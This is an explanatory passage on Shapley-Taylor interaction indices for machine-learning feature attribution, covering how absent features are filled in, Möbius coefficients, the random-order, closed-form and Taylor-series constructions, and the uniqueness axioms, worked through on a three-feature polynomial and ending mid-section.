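# Shapley-Taylor interaction indices: construction, main effects, and interventional versus observational expectations

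## Treating a prediction as a game between features

The Shapley-Taylor interaction index explains a single output of a machine-learning model by splitting it into a sum of numbers, one for each input feature (a column of the data, such as a person's age) and one for each group of features up to a size that the user picks. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) introduced it as an extension of the Shapley value, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who cooperated.

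The wider problem is called feature attribution. Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from income, age and debt. Its average output is 0.10, and its output for one applicant is 0.35. An attribution divides the difference of 0.25 among the three features, and a feature's share, such as the one for age, may be negative.

In a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$, each feature has its own term, so $\beta_ix_i$ seems the natural share for feature $i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this choice implicitly makes a comparison with someone whose value for feature $i$ is zero, which is impossible for a feature such as height. A decision tree or neural network usually has no separate term for each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

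Cooperative game theory has a standard way to handle that kind of dependence. Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees come to work, and we know the profit for every possible set of employees. The game is this table of profits, and the problem is to decide how much to pay each employee. For a model, the players are the features. Write $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ for the set of features, $x$ for the input to explain and $f$ for the model. The characteristic function $v$, also called the value function or the game, assigns to every set $S$ of features a number $v(S)$, which is the model's output when only the features in $S$ count as known. With all features known, $v(N)=f(x)$. Game theorists usually require $v(\emptyset)=0$, but a model's output with nothing known is rarely zero, so the amount to divide is $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

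### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes, so $f$ alone does not determine $v(S)$. We also have to choose what replaces the features outside $S$.

This decision is separate from the choice of attribution rule. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. They found that three independent choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results. The Shapley value and the Shapley-Taylor index are both ways of summarising the results, and either can be applied to any $v$.

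*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three removal conventions as the most popular. To see how they differ, consider a model that predicts salary from age and years of work experience, applied to a 60-year-old with 35 years of experience. When $S=\{\text{age}\}$, the model receives the age, 60, but still needs a number for experience.

A fixed baseline supplies the same number every time, from a reference input $b$ that the analyst picks in advance:

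$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}}).$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and "rest" stands for the features outside $S$. The resulting $v$ is the baseline game. It needs only one model run per set, but the results can depend heavily on $b$, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example with a linear model and an all-zeros baseline. A man's gender feature receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model and the man are the same in every respect that matters.

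The interventional expectation replaces the single reference with an average over the data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

For the salary model, this means combining the 60-year-old's age with the experience of each person in the data, including 22-year-olds who started work last year. The result is the same as using each row of the data as the baseline for a separate game and averaging the games, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call the method "random baseline" Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. When several features are absent, their values all come from the same row, which preserves any dependence among them but removes their dependence on the known features.

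The observational expectation keeps that link:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Now the experience values come only from people aged 60. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the computation on a dataset as keeping the rows that agree with $x$ on every feature in $S$ and averaging the model's output over them. With continuous features, hardly any two rows agree exactly, so in practice the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution some other way.

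Under all three conventions $v(N)=f(x)$, since nothing is left to fill in. The interventional and observational expectations also share $v(\emptyset)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the average output, so they divide the same total and can differ only on the other subsets of features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the two expectations agree if the features are statistically independent, and that for a linear model the interventional expectation equals the baseline game with $b$ set to the mean of the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two expectations agree only under independence. That is slightly too strong, since a constant model has the same $v$ under both, but one should expect them to differ when features are correlated.

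### What "interventional" means here

The terminology is inconsistent. "Marginal" and "interventional" usually name the same expectation, as do "conditional" and "observational". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses "interventional" and "observational". The 2017 paper on SHAP, the best-known software package, added to the confusion by defining the game with the observational expectation and then using the interventional one as an approximation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional version as the most common value function.

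The causal language goes back to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They borrowed the *do*-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, where $do(X_1=x_1)$ means that someone sets a variable by hand, as opposed to observing that it has a certain value. Their key step is to distinguish the true features of a person from the numbers that somebody feeds into the program. Overwriting one of those numbers leaves the other numbers as they were. It follows that

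$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\big],$$

with the remaining inputs in their ordinary, unconditioned distribution, which statisticians call the marginal distribution. The derivation needs only one causal fact, that a program's inputs cause its output. It does not depend on how age causes experience, or on any other causal relation outside the computer.

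Causal Shapley methods intervene on a causal model of the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bicycle rentals. When the season is set to winter, the causal method fills in winter temperatures, because winter makes the weather cold, while the interventional expectation fills in temperatures from the whole year. When the temperature is set to 13 degrees instead, both methods draw the season from the whole year, because changing the temperature does not change the season. The observational expectation draws only seasons that fit a 13-degree day.

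Heskes and colleagues chose the word "causal" because "interventional" already had another meaning. The new term has not reduced the confusion much, since *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the marginal version with a *do*-operator, and *Null importance* (2026) uses the same kind of expression for causal Shapley values. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity. It is safest to check which distribution a paper draws the absent features from.

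### What a group of features adds jointly

Once $v$ is in place, the simplest quantity to compute from it is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a set $T$ that does not contain it:

$$\delta_i v(T)=v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T).$$

(This "marginal" has nothing to do with marginal distributions; it is the economist's word for the effect of adding one more.) The marginal contribution of $i$ may change when another feature $j$ is already present. The size of that change is the discrete derivative for the pair:

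$$\delta_{ij}v(T)=\delta_i v(T\cup\{j\})-\delta_i v(T).$$

In terms of $v$, this is the value with both features added to $T$, minus the two values with only one of them added, plus $v(T)$ itself. The result is zero if $j$ makes no difference to what $i$ adds. A positive value means that the two features add more together than separately, and a negative value means that they overlap. The formula is the counterpart, for sets, of a mixed second derivative in calculus. Repeating the step gives the discrete derivative for any set $S$ disjoint from $T$:

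$$\delta_S v(T)=\sum_{W\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|W|}\,v(T\cup W).$$

For three features the signs are plus for the triple, minus for the pairs, plus for the single features and minus for $T$ alone.

The Möbius coefficient of $S$ is its discrete derivative when no other feature is present, $m(S)=\delta_S v(\emptyset)$. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, where the players are an AI agent's stored memories, Behnam (2026) describes it as the part of the value that a set creates jointly and none of its proper subsets creates. One can compute the coefficients from the bottom up, starting with $m(\emptyset)=v(\emptyset)$ and then, for each larger set $S$, subtracting the coefficients of all its proper subsets from $v(S)$.

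*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses a three-player game small enough to work through by hand. The first row of numbers comes from that paper, and the second follows from the first.

| $S$ | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| $m(S)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

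Feature 2 alone is worth 2 and feature 3 alone is worth 4, but together they are worth 7, so the pair has a coefficient of 1. Feature 1 adds 1 whatever else is present, so every group of two or more features that contains it has a coefficient of zero.

The coefficients in the second row add up to 8, which is $v(N)$. This holds for every set in every game:

$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}m(S).$$

To prove it, substitute the definition of $m(S)$ into the right-hand side and collect the terms that contain $v(A)$ for some fixed subset $A$ of $T$. There is one such term for each set $S$ between $A$ and $T$, with sign $(-1)^{|S|-|A|}$. If $A$ is smaller than $T$, half of those sets have an even number of extra members and half an odd number, so the signs cancel. Only $v(T)$ remains. The characteristic function and its Möbius coefficients therefore contain the same information in two arrangements. Discrete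 derivatives at larger sets are sums of coefficients too:

$$\delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}m(S\cup L).$$

When other features are present, a pair's discrete derivative is thus the sum of the pair's own coefficient and the coefficients of every larger group made up of the pair and one or more of those features.

### The Shapley value

To turn the table into a single number per feature, Gevaert and Saeys first try averaging $v(S)$ over all the sets that contain a given player. This gives 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25, but there is only 8 to share.

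The Shapley value averages marginal contributions instead. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\;\delta_i v(S).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of $S$ come first and $i$ comes next. In the three-player game, feature 2 adds 2 in the three orders where it comes before feature 3 and 3 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Features 1 and 3 have Shapley values of 1 and 4.5, and the three values sum to 8.

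Four axioms single out this rule. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, explain them in terms of salaries. Efficiency requires the salaries to add up to the whole gain, $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. By symmetry, two employees who would add the same amount to every team earn the same. Linearity covers someone who works at two companies: the combined salary is the sum of the two separate ones, and if a company's gains shrink by some factor, its salaries shrink by the same factor. The dummy axiom gives nothing to an employee who never adds anything. (Some authors, Gevaert and Saeys among them, call that last condition "null" and keep "dummy" for a stronger one, under which a player who always adds the same amount receives exactly that amount. The Shapley value satisfies both.)

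The proof that no other rule satisfies all four also shows what the Shapley value does with joint effects. Consider the simplest game of pure teamwork, in which $v(S)=1$ if $S$ contains every member of some non-empty group $R$, and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. Features outside $R$ never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts sum to 1. Each member must get $1/|R|$. Apart from the constant $v(\emptyset)$, every game is a sum of such teamwork games, each multiplied by the Möbius coefficient $m(R)$ of its group. Linearity then leaves only one possibility:

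$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the features in its group. In the example, feature 2 receives its individual coefficient of 2 plus half of the coefficient of 1 that it shares with feature 3.

None of this helps with the choice of $v$. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, stress that the axioms govern only the aggregation of the sets' values, and that no aggregation rule can make up for a badly chosen characteristic function. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly object to appeals to Shapley's uniqueness theorem, because it gives one answer per game and the same model and input can define many games.

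Equal splitting also loses information, even when everyone agrees on $v$. Laberge and Pequignot consider a model that outputs 1 if both of its features are positive and 0 otherwise, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(-1,-1)$. Changing only one feature from its baseline value leaves the output at 0, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. At the same input and baseline, the Shapley values are also 1/2 each for a model that adds half a point for each positive feature and for one that outputs 1 if at least one feature is positive.

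| Model | $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $m(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Half a point each | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| At least one positive | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In one model the features have an effect only together, in another they act separately, and in the third they duplicate each other. The Shapley values alone cannot distinguish these cases, and for some tasks the distinction is what matters. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a sentiment model, where a word like "not" should matter through its interaction with the "good" or "bad" that follows. They write that if no such interaction turns up, the network needs fixing.

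The Möbius coefficients describe the game completely, but there are $2^n$ of them, more than a million for 20 features. An interaction index instead reports attributions for groups of up to $k$ features, where $k$ is the order of explanation, so it needs a rule for handling the coefficients of larger groups. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the coefficients of groups with fewer than $k$ features unchanged and distributes the rest among the groups of exactly $k$ features.

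## How the Shapley-Taylor index is built

The Shapley value comes from adding features one at a time in a random order. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the same device to decide which groups of size $k$ receive the value that larger groups create. They then derive a closed formula for the result and show that a Taylor series produces the same numbers, hence the name. (Later papers usually cite Dhamdhere and colleagues as "Sundararajan et al.", because the proceedings of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning list Sundararajan first.)

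A small model is enough to follow every step. It has three inputs, each either 0 or 1:

$$f(x)=2x_1+x_2+4x_1x_2+6x_1x_2x_3.$$

The task is to explain the polynomial's output at $(1,1,1)$, which is 13, with absent features set to the baseline value 0. Then $x_i=1$ means that feature $i$ is present, so the polynomial is also the characteristic function.

| $S$ | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
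|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| $m(S)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Möbius coefficients are the coefficients of the polynomial, since a product such as $x_1x_2$ equals 1 exactly when both of its features are present. In an explanation of order 2, the single features keep their coefficients of 2, 1 and 0, and the 4 goes to the pair {1,2}. The 6 appears only when all three features are present, but an order-2 explanation has no attribution for the triple, so the 6 must be assigned to smaller sets.

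### Random orderings

Fix the order of explanation $k$ and put the features in some order $\pi$. For a group $S$, let $\pi^S$ be the set of features that come before every member of $S$. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, describe the same set as everything that precedes the first member of $S$ to appear, which is often easier to picture. For this one ordering, the attribution to $S$ is

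$$I_{S,\pi}=\begin{cases}\delta_S v(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[2pt] \delta_S v(\pi^S) & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

The Shapley-Taylor index $I_S$ is the average of $I_{S,\pi}$ over all $n!$ orderings. Groups with more than $k$ features get no attribution.

The ordering makes no difference for groups smaller than $k$, so the average is the Möbius coefficient $m(S)$. At order 2, this is the main effect $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$, the amount a feature adds when it is the only one known. In the example, the main effects are 2, 1 and 0.

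For the pairs we need the discrete derivatives. If feature 3 does not come first, nothing precedes both members of the pair {1,2}, and the discrete derivative is $7-2-1+0=4$. If feature 3 does come first, the calculation takes place with feature 3 already present: $13-2-1+0=10$. Feature 3 comes first in a third of the orderings, so the pair gets

$$\tfrac23\cdot 4+\tfrac13\cdot 10=6.$$

With only three features, the attributions to all the pairs depend on nothing except which feature comes first.

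| First feature | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The main effects add up to 3 and the pairs to 10, which makes 13.

Every row of the table has the same sum. In each row, the pair {1,2} keeps its own 4, and the triple's whole 6 goes to the two features that arrive last, as a pair. For example, when feature 1 comes first, features 2 and 3 complete the triple, so {2,3} gets the 6.

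The same thing happens in every game. The previous section showed that $\delta_S v(\pi^S)$ is the sum of the coefficients $m(S\cup L)$ over all subsets $L$ of $\pi^S$. So if a group $T$ has at least $k$ members, its coefficient $m(T)$ counts towards $S$ only if $S$ lies inside $T$ and all the other members of $T$ come before all of $S$. The only group of size $k$ that meets this condition is the last $k$ members of $T$ to arrive, so each ordering assigns $m(T)$ to exactly one group of size $k$.

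Averaging is now easy. In a random order, every group of $k$ members of $T$ is equally likely to come last, and there are $\binom{|T|}{k}$ such groups. This gives the Möbius form of the index for groups of size $k$:

$$I_S=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}}\qquad\text{for } |S|=k.$$

In the example, $\binom32=3$, so each pair gets a third of the triple's 6. The attributions are $4+2=6$, $0+2=2$ and $0+2=2$, as before.

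Gevaert and Saeys point out that because the attributions add up to the correct total in every ordering, they would still do so whatever distribution over orderings replaced the uniform one. If feature 3 always came first, for example, the pair {1,2} would get 10 and the other two pairs would get nothing. The uniform distribution avoids favouring particular pairs in this way.

### The closed form

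Averaging over all orderings repeats a lot of work, because many orderings have the same $\pi^S$. It is quicker to ask how often $\pi^S$ equals a particular set $T$. That happens when the members of $T$ fill the first $|T|$ positions and a member of $S$ comes next. There are $|T|!$ ways to arrange $T$, $k$ choices for the member of $S$, and $(n-|T|-1)!$ ways to arrange everything after it. Dividing by $n!$ gives the probability

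$$\frac{k\,|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}=\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}},$$

and hence the closed form

$$I_S=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\qquad\text{for } |S|=k.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues derive this formula with a longer argument. They start from the Möbius form, write each coefficient as an alternating sum of discrete derivatives, and evaluate the resulting sum of binomial coefficients with an integral. Counting orderings gives the same weights and shows why they add up to 1, since they are probabilities. For groups of size $k$, the index is therefore a weighted average of discrete derivatives. For example, when $k = 2$, two features that reinforce each other whatever else is present have a positive pair attribution.

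With three features and $k=2$, the weights are 2/3 for the empty set and 1/3 for the remaining feature, as in the hand calculation. With more features, the average still gives more weight to small sets. In a random ordering, any third feature comes before both members of a pair with probability 1/3, so the index measures a pair's interaction when, on average, a third of the other features are present, compared with half for the Shapley value.

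The closed form holds only for groups of exactly $k$ features, and the literature contains at least two misprints. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) states the random-order definition correctly but prints the weights with the factor $k/n$ for all groups of up to $k$ features. At order 2, that formula would give each single feature twice its Shapley value, which in the example is 12, 10 and 4 instead of 2, 1 and 0.

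The other misprint involves a rival index. In an appendix, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, give a Shapley-Taylor formula whose weights amount to

$$\frac{|T|!\,(n-k-|T|)!}{(n-k+1)!}.$$

These are the weights of the Shapley interaction index, the older index of Grabisch and Roubens, which merges the members of $S$ into a single player before shuffling. In a three-feature game, the remaining feature then comes before the merged pair half the time. With these weights, the pairs in the example would get 7, 3 and 3, and adding the main effects would give a total of 16 instead of 13. The error does not affect Kim and Lee's algorithm, because it computes a third index, Faith-Shap. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the correct formulas for both the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. Adding up the attributions for a small game is a quick way to catch errors of this kind.

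### The Taylor series

A Taylor series reconstructs the value of a function at one point from its derivatives at another. The characteristic function has no derivatives in the ordinary sense, since a feature is either present or absent, so the first step is to extend it to a smooth function. The standard way to do this is the multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972:

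$$\bar v(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i),\qquad 0\le p_i\le 1.$$

Marichal and Mathonet (2010) recount Owen's interpretation in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. If each feature $i$ is present independently with probability $p_i$, the product is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ are present, and $\bar v$ is the expected value of the game. When every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, there is no randomness, so $\bar v$ equals $v$.

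Multiplying out the brackets turns the formula into a polynomial with the Möbius coefficients as its coefficients:

$$\bar v(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}m(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i.$$

For the example, this is $2p_1+p_2+4p_1p_2+6p_1p_2p_3$, the original polynomial with probabilities in place of zeros and ones. If every feature is present with probability 1/2, it equals 3.25, the plain average of the eight values of $v$ in the table.

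The function $\bar v$ is called multilinear because it is linear in each $p_i$ when the others are held fixed. Its partial derivative with respect to $p_i$ is therefore the difference between its values at $p_i=1$ and $p_i=0$. The notation $D_S\bar v$ means the derivative taken once with respect to $p_i$ for each feature $i$ in $S$. Its value at $p$ is the expected value of the discrete derivative $\delta_S v$ when each feature $i$ outside $S$ is present with probability $p_i$.

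Now give all features the same probability $t$ and define $g(t)=\bar v(t,\dots,t)$. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, $g$ moves along the diagonal of the cube from $g(0)=v(\emptyset)$, where nothing is known, to $g(1)=v(N)$, where everything is. In the example,

$$g(t)=3t+4t^2+6t^3.$$

Taylor's theorem, with the expansion at 0 and $k-1$ terms, gives

$$g(1)-g(0)=\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{g^{(j)}(0)}{j!}+\int_0^1\frac{(1-t)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\,g^{(k)}(t)\,dt.$$

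The integral is the remainder, the part of the change that the first $k-1$ terms miss. Because the formula includes it, the equation is exact. (The paper calls it a Lagrange remainder, but that name normally belongs to a version that evaluates the derivative at one unspecified intermediate point. The formula that Dhamdhere and colleagues actually use is the integral form.)

For $k=2$ there is one Taylor term, $g'(0)=3$. The second derivative is $g''(t)=8+36t$, so the remainder is

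$$\int_0^1(1-t)(8+36t)\,dt=10.$$

These are the sum of the main effects and the sum of the pair attributions.

The expansion also gives the individual attributions. By the chain rule, $g^{(j)}(t)$ is a sum of partial derivatives over all ordered lists of $j$ features. Lists that repeat a feature contribute zero, since $\bar v$ is linear in each variable, and each group of $j$ different features turns up in $j!$ lists. The factor $j!$ cancels the one in the Taylor formula:

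$$\frac{g^{(j)}(t)}{j!}=\sum_{|S|=j}D_S\bar v(t,\dots,t).$$

At $t=0$, every product in $D_S\bar v$ that contains a variable is zero, leaving only $m(S)$. So the Taylor term of order $j$ is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of the groups of size $j$. The 3 in the example is $2+1+0$.

The same substitution in the remainder gives each group of size $k$ an integral of its own:

$$I_S=\int_0^1 k(1-t)^{k-1}\,D_S\bar v(t,\dots,t)\,dt\qquad\text{for } |S|=k.$$

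For the pair {1,2}, the derivative along the diagonal is $4+6t$, and the integral of $2(1-t)(4+6t)$ is 6. For each of the other pairs, the derivative is $6t$ and the integral is 2.

To confirm that the integral agrees with the Möbius form in general, write the derivative on the diagonal as the sum of $m(T)\,t^{|T|-k}$ over all $T$ containing $S$. Each coefficient then comes with the factor

$$k\int_0^1 t^{|T|-k}(1-t)^{k-1}\,dt=k\,B(|T|-k+1,\,k)=\frac{1}{\binom{|T|}{k}},$$

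where $B$ is the Beta function, a standard integral that for whole numbers equals $B(a,b)=(a-1)!\,(b-1)!/(a+b-1)!$. The last proof in the original appendix, which writes $w$ for the size of the large group, has $B(w+1,k)$ at this point and should have $B(w-k+1,k)$. For a triple at order 2 the printed expression would come to 1/10, whereas the correct one is 1/3. The lines on either side of it are right, so the theorem stands.

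The agreement can also be seen without working out any integrals. If each feature has an independent random arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1, then sorting the features by arrival time produces a uniformly random order. The first of the $k$ members of $S$ arrives at a time $t$ with probability density $k(1-t)^{k-1}$, and by then each feature outside $S$ has arrived with probability $t$. The expected discrete derivative at that moment is $D_S\bar v(t,\dots,t)$. Averaging over $t$ gives exactly the remainder integral, which therefore equals the index given by the random-order definition.

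At $k=1$ the density is flat, and the integral reduces to Owen's theorem that the Shapley value of a feature is the average of its partial derivative along the diagonal. For larger $k$ the density is higher near $t=0$, where few other features are present. The Shapley interaction index uses the flat weighting for groups of every size, as Tsai and colleagues note. With that weighting, the integral of $4+6t$ is 7, the same value that the misprinted weights gave for {1,2}.

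### The five axioms

The index is one reasonable construction, but someone else might divide the triple's 6 differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend their choice with five axioms, four of which extend the axioms behind the Shapley value.

1. Linearity: each group's attribution is linear in the game, as the Shapley value is.
2. Dummy: if feature $i$ adds the same amount to every set, its own attribution is that amount, and every larger group that contains $i$ gets zero.
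3. Symmetry: relabelling the features relabels the attributions and has no other effect.
4. Efficiency: the attributions to all non-empty groups of up to $k$ features add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
5. Interaction distribution: suppose that a game is worth a constant $c$ when every member of a group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Then any group that is a proper part of $T$ and has fewer than $k$ members gets zero.

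Two of these axioms are stated slightly loosely in the original paper. The efficiency sum there runs over all sets of size at most $k$, which would include the empty set. The index defines the empty set's value as $v(\emptyset)$, so including it would bring the sum to $v(N)$. Tsai and colleagues and Fumagalli and colleagues both explicitly exclude it. The dummy axiom, as printed, assigns zero to every group that contains the dummy feature, but this has to exclude the feature on its own.

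The new axiom, interaction distribution, concerns the games of pure teamwork from the proof of Shapley's theorem. In a machine-learning model, these games correspond to feature crosses, which are products of several features with one coefficient, such as $6x_1x_2x_3$. No single feature or pair in this example has any effect on its own. At order 2 or higher, the axiom rules out crediting the single features for the product. More generally, in an index of order $k$, an attribution to a group of fewer than $k$ features may reflect only interactions of exactly that group's size.

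Groups of size $k$ are the exception, because the value of larger groups must be divided among them. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the explanation "reductive", since at $k = 2$ a pair's attribution combines the interaction of its two features with shares of larger interactions. Their remedy is to raise $k$, which makes the explanation longer.

The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, is needed because the other four do not determine a unique index. An order-2 explanation could give every feature its ordinary Shapley value and every pair zero. It would be linear and symmetric, treat dummy features correctly and have the right total, so it would satisfy the first four axioms while ignoring interactions. In the example, it would assign 6, 5 and 2 to the features. The four axioms require only that the triple's 6 be split into equal shares $a$ for the three features and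 equal shares $b$ for the three pairs, with $3a+3b=6$. Interaction distribution sets $a=0$, so $b=2$.

Tsai and colleagues accept the first four axioms but reject the fifth, interaction distribution. The first four leave more than one possible index, and Faith-Shap is the one they choose because it best fits the whole game. They consider interaction distribution less natural than Shapley's axioms and object that it favours groups of size $k$. The uniqueness theorem does not rebut that objection, because it assumes the axiom.

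### Why only one index satisfies them

The proof follows the same plan as the one for the Shapley value. It first establishes the result for unanimity games, which are games of pure teamwork, and then extends it to other games by linearity. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) likens the second step to a Fourier series, which builds a periodic function from sines and cosines.

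Let $v_T$ be the unanimity game of a non-empty group $T$, worth 1 when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature outside $T$ never changes the value of $v_T$, so by the dummy axiom, any index that satisfies the five axioms assigns zero to every group not contained in $T$.

If $T$ has fewer than $k$ members, the interaction distribution axiom assigns zero to every proper subset of $T$. The only group left is then $T$, which gets the full 1 by efficiency.

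If $T$ has at least $k$ members, the interaction distribution axiom assigns zero to all groups smaller than $k$, which leaves the groups of exactly $k$ members of $T$. Swapping members of $T$ does not change the game, so by symmetry these groups all get the same attribution. There are $\binom{|T|}{k}$ of them, and by efficiency their attributions add up to 1, so each gets $1/\binom{|T|}{k}$.

That settles every unanimity game. Every other game is a sum of these, weighted by the Möbius coefficients, plus the constant $v(\emptyset)$, which contributes nothing to any non-empty group. Linearity then determines all the attributions:

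$$I_S=\begin{cases}m(S) & \text{if } 0<|S|<k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

This is the Möbius form of the Shapley-Taylor index, so no other index can satisfy all five axioms.

The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies these axioms. Linearity holds because discrete derivatives and averages are linear, and symmetry holds because all orderings count equally. Efficiency follows from the argument about the last $k$ arrivals, because every coefficient of a large group goes to exactly one group of size $k$ and the smaller groups keep their own. Interaction distribution holds because the only non-zero Möbius coefficient of the game in the axiom belongs to $T$, so a smaller group with fewer than $k$ members gets zero.

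The dummy axiom needs one line of algebra. For a group $S$ of at least two features that includes $i$,

$$\delta_S v(T)=\delta_{S\setminus\{i\}}v(T\cup\{i\})-\delta_{S\setminus\{i\}}v(T).$$

If $i$ adds the same constant to every coalition, the two terms on the right are equal and their difference is zero. The main effect of $i$ is then that constant, whatever the ordering.

The symmetry axiom singles out the uniform distribution over orderings. Without it, other distributions give further indices that satisfy the remaining four axioms. Gevaert and Saeys leave open the converse question of whether every index that averages discrete derivatives with probability weights, and satisfies efficiency and interaction distribution, must come from some distribution over orderings. The answer is known to be yes for attributions to single features.

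### From the Shapley value to the Möbius coefficients

When $k=1$, there are no smaller groups, and the attribution to feature $i$ is the sum of $m(T)/|T|$ over all groups $T$ that contain it, which is the Shapley value. When $k=n$, the index lists the Möbius coefficients without any sharing. Every group smaller than $n$ keeps its own coefficient, and the full feature set gets only $m(N)$ because no larger group exists.

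With three features, order 2 is the only case in between.

| Group | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | – | 6 | 4 |
| {1,3} | – | 2 | 0 |
| {2,3} | – | 2 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | – | – | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Feature 3 shows how much the order of explanation can matter. Its Shapley value is 2, but at order 2 its main effect is 0, and its contribution appears only in the pairs {1,3} and {2,3}. Neither pair has an interaction of its own. With feature 2 absent, for example, the value of features 1 and 3 together is the sum of their separate values. Each pair's attribution of 2 is a third of the triple's 6, and it becomes 0 at order 3.

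Sharing can also hide an interaction. If the last coefficient of the model is changed from 6 to −12, the pair {1,2} still has its own coefficient of 4, but its share of the triple is now −4, so its attribution at order 2 is zero. A zero for a pair therefore proves only that the pair's discrete derivatives average to zero under the weights of the closed form, and the two features may still interact.

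Raising $k$ from 2 to 3 leaves the main effects unchanged and replaces each pair's attribution with its Möbius coefficient. The effects of interactions among three or more features, previously included in the pairs' attributions, go to the triples instead. If the model has no interactions among more than $k$ features, the order-$k$ explanation already lists every non-zero Möbius coefficient, and a higher order would only add zeros. The number of attributions grows quickly with $k$. With 20 features, there are 20 attributions at order 1, 210 at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3.

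## The order-2 main effect as a difference of two values

At order 2 or higher, a single feature $i$ is a group smaller than $k$, so its attribution is its discrete derivative with no other feature present. That alternating sum has only two terms, one for each subset of $\{i\}$:

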